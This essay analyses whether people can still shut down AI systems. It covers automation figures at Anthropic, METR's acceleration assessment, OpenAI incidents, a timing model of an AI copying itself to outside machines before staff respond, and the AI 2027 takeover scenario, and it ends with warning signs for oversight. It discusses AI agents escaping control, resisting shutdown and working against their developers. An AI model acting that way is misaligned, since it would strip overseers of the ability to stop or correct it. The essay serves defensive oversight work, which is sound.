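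People need time to think before they can decide. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an Anthropic study which found that the company's agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. It is reassuring that people are still giving instructions and approvals, but the waiting also creates a strong incentive to remove them, because an agent that never had to wait would finish the same work in a fifth of the time. Employees already feel the pressure. One engineer quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention."

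Whether machines carry out an order can change much faster, because it depends on permissions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an emergency in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude tested settings one by one on the running jobs, found the one that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days. Nothing went wrong as a result of giving Claude access, and most managers would make the same choice. But people grant broad access quickly in emergencies, and someone has to remember to revoke it afterward.

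To have someone on duty at all times who can disconnect the racks, a site needs at least five full-time employees who can do it, because a week has 168 hours and each employee works about 40 of them. With four, some shifts have nobody, even before anyone takes a holiday. An owner who cuts staff to save money may not notice falling below five, because the site still runs normally.

The ability to manage without AI probably erodes most slowly, but is also slow to rebuild. NDTV reports that junior employees fell from 21 to 14 percent of Anthropic's technical staff after early 2025, and from 27 to 9 percent of its technical hires. The company tripled in size within a year, so it may well employ more juniors than before. Still, juniors become the next decade's experts, and they now make up a smaller share of the staff. Experienced staff can also lose touch with the work. One Anthropic employee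 had written no code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

### What the automation figures measure

Anthropic reports that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. The company rates its work on a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, or "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work had reached at least AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

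These ratings are uncertain. Anthropic used its own models to make them from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today notes that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is a risk.

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its production code in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure includes only lines that Anthropic could trace to Claude. It may be too low, because the tracing has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines. Company leaders have given 90 percent or more for a broader count that includes scripts and experiments.

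The most independent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and none of it to faster growth in training compute. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

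None of these figures measures whether people can still shut the systems down. If AI led 90 percent of a company's research but no agent could change a login, a scheduler or a monitor, staff could stop everything within a minute. If AI led only 1 percent of the research at a second company, but one agent administered the server that checks every employee's login, staff there might be locked out. The second company would look much safer by Anthropic's index, even though it would be in greater danger.

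The other figures also don't measure how easily people could stop the AI. Claude could write 80 percent of a company's code without touching the part that handles shutdown, or it could write only a few lines and introduce a fault in the program that cancels jobs. Thirty thousand agents may be as easy to stop as ten if they all need permission from one service that people control.

Automation provides indirect evidence about the ability to decide, because a company loses more by stopping when AI does more of the work. A company would learn more about the other abilities from a surprise drill that records what share of its agents have stopped after one minute, ten minutes and an hour. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the research organization GovAI, also argues that existing data may not show whether oversight can keep pace, and proposes tracking how researchers spend their time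 and how often AI systems subvert controls.

### Slow buildings and fast permissions

A large data center takes years to plan, build and connect to the grid, and replacing its equipment takes several more. Robots that could maintain it without people are still in trials. Physical control therefore changes slowly enough for a company or regulator to notice. An owner who wanted to run a site without human staff would have to order machines, rebuild aisles and dismiss people, and each step would leave records.

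The amount of AI work done in a data center can grow much faster than the data center itself. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 came from getting more agent work out of each unit of computing power. Some of that gain may be due to better chip designs, but software improvements also apply to chips already installed. A site could therefore run many more agents with the same staff, breakers and power bill.

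Permissions change faster still. An administrator can give an agent control over an access system in an afternoon, without the construction permits or deliveries that might alert others. The administrator can revoke that control just as quickly, but by then the agent may have created accounts or started programs, as OpenAI found in July when it had to remove 22 administrator accounts. Removing everything that resulted from the access requires a search, and the people searching can't be sure they have found it all.

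The agents' own abilities change over months. METR forecast that rogue deployments would become much more robust within months. That forecast was about what agents could do if they tried, and a company could offset part of the increase by improving its defenses. Still, a shutdown procedure that worked against the agents of early 2026 needs testing again with each new generation of models.

### A timing model

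These different speeds matter because a shutdown is a race. Suppose an AI starts to secure an alternative, such as a copy of itself on machines its owners don't know about. People win if

detection + decision + execution < A,

where A is the time the AI needs, counted from the same starting moment. The table runs the model twice, using OpenAI's response times from the July attack and the September 20 training incident. It combines decision and execution because the available timelines don't separate them.

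| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Time the AI needs (A) | 90 days (assumed) | 1 hour (assumed) |
| Detection | 188 hours (observed, July) | 15 minutes (observed, September) |
| Decision and execution | 5 hours 34 minutes (observed, July) | About 2.5 hours (observed, September) |
| Total response | About 8 days | About 2 hours 45 minutes |
| Result | People win with 82 days to spare | People are 1 hour 45 minutes too late |

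In the slow case, the AI has to recruit helpers who rent a building and buy servers, so even July's poor response is good enough. In the fast case, it already has a login for an outside cloud account with suitable chips. It only has to send itself there and start up, so people lose even though they respond about 70 times faster than in the slow case.

A, the time the AI needs, has the largest effect because its two assumed values differ by a factor of more than 2,000. People can lengthen A before an incident by limiting what agents may access, blocking outside connections and protecting credentials. These measures help even if nobody notices the AI's attempt.

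Once an attempt has begun, the speed of detection matters most. Detection took 15 minutes in one of OpenAI's two incidents and 188 hours in the other, a factor of about 750, while the time taken by the rest of the response differed by a factor of little more than two. Two incidents at one company are a small sample, and they probably make detection look better than it is, because incidents that nobody has noticed have no recorded detection time.

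When detection works well, the decision to stop the job becomes the main delay. In the fast case, if staff used the full half hour allowed by OpenAI's later rule and then stopped the job through Control Room in 35 seconds, they would finish about 46 minutes after the attempt began, with 14 minutes to spare. But OpenAI's monitoring tools may take up to 30 minutes to issue an alert. A 30-minute alert delay would bring the total to an hour and 35 seconds, which is 35 seconds too late.

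The model also gives a rough idea of how fast a comfortable margin could disappear. Anthropic says that the length of tasks AI can complete reliably has been doubling about every four months. Suppose, for illustration, that the time an AI needs to secure an alternative halves at the same pace, starting from 90 days. It would fall below July's eight-day response time after about 14 months and below September's after about 38 months. The faster response would therefore delay that point by two years, or by one year if the time halved every two months.

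A company that relies on that smooth curve could think it has more warning than it does. The slow case becomes the fast one as soon as somebody gives an agent an outside cloud account, which could happen on any day, even without progress in AI.

### Forecasts of gradual and sudden loss

Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual disempowerment in which people lose the ability to decide and manage without AI over years, while the switches still work. Control could erode faster in the last of three possible futures that Anthropic's essay considers. In the first, progress stalls near today's level, which Anthropic thinks unlikely. In the second, AI automates most of its own development while people still choose the direction, and Anthropic believes the industry is probably heading there. In the third, AI systems design their own successors without people, a process known as recursive self-improvement.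 Anthropic fears that rare faults in today's models could then become more common and less well understood with each generation, until people lost control.

The best-known detailed scenario of rapid change is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company automates its AI research during 2027. Its models begin to reason in a form that people can't read, so the company can no longer see much of what they are doing. Staff then find evidence that the newest model is working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee locks the model down and returns to older systems that people can monitor. In the other, the committee keeps using the model for fear of losing to China. The AI then gains influence over government and industry, builds a robot economy, and kills nearly everyone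 in 2030.

Even in this fast scenario, the switch works for a time and people know they may need it. In the second ending, they choose not to use it, and they lose physical control only years later, once robots can replace them. *AI 2027* therefore warns as much about people who could act but wouldn't, the third view of the backstop, as about an AI that disables its off switch.

METR's November findings have made the faster forecasts harder to dismiss. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also points out that Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who helped investigate the July attack, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

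There are reasons to expect something slower. Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own real work in November, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Work that AI can't do also limits the overall pace, an effect that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor s, the whole process speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s).

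The Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that were accurate for 52 percent of the work and the rest went no faster, the work overall would go 1.9 times as fast. This is only an illustration, because people often overestimate such gains and benchmark scores don't measure the speed of research directly. But it shows how a large gain for individuals could mean only a modest one for the company. People still read, question and approve things in the slow half, so a company that removed this bottleneck would also remove some of its oversight.

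Predicting how fast AI will progress is not enough to predict when people will lose control. An intelligence explosion inside a well-isolated cluster might leave all five abilities intact for a while, and someone could remove one of them by carelessly granting a permission in a year with no AI progress. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that an extreme "intelligence explosion" may be difficult to detect or rule out beforehand. A company therefore takes a risk if it waits for signs of one before checking its shutdown path.

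### What to watch for

Loss of control could be gradual and its discovery sudden, because people may learn that an ability has gone only when they try to use it. Several warning signs are visible earlier:

- A site has a manual shutdown procedure that nobody has tested since the last major change to its network, staff or power equipment.
- An agent can create accounts, change permissions, edit monitoring rules or approve its own requests. A company can check this by listing every account with those rights and asking who or what uses it.
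- On some shifts, nobody on site knows how to disconnect the racks or has the authority to do it.
- Drills take longer each time, or staff find agents still running that were missing from their list.
- Agents spend much less time waiting for people, and the company can't say which approvals it has dropped.
- A team can't get through a normal working day with its AI switched off, although it could a year earlier.

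An inspector could check most of these in a day, but companies hold most of the facts. According to CSET, public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases of information". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's assessment by saying the details could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable argument for hiding research methods, but it hardly applies to drill results, because a rival couldn't train a better model by learning that a company took 40 minutes to stop its agents. An attacker might benefit from knowing which site was slowest, so companies could publish their overall times and give the details for each site only to inspectors.
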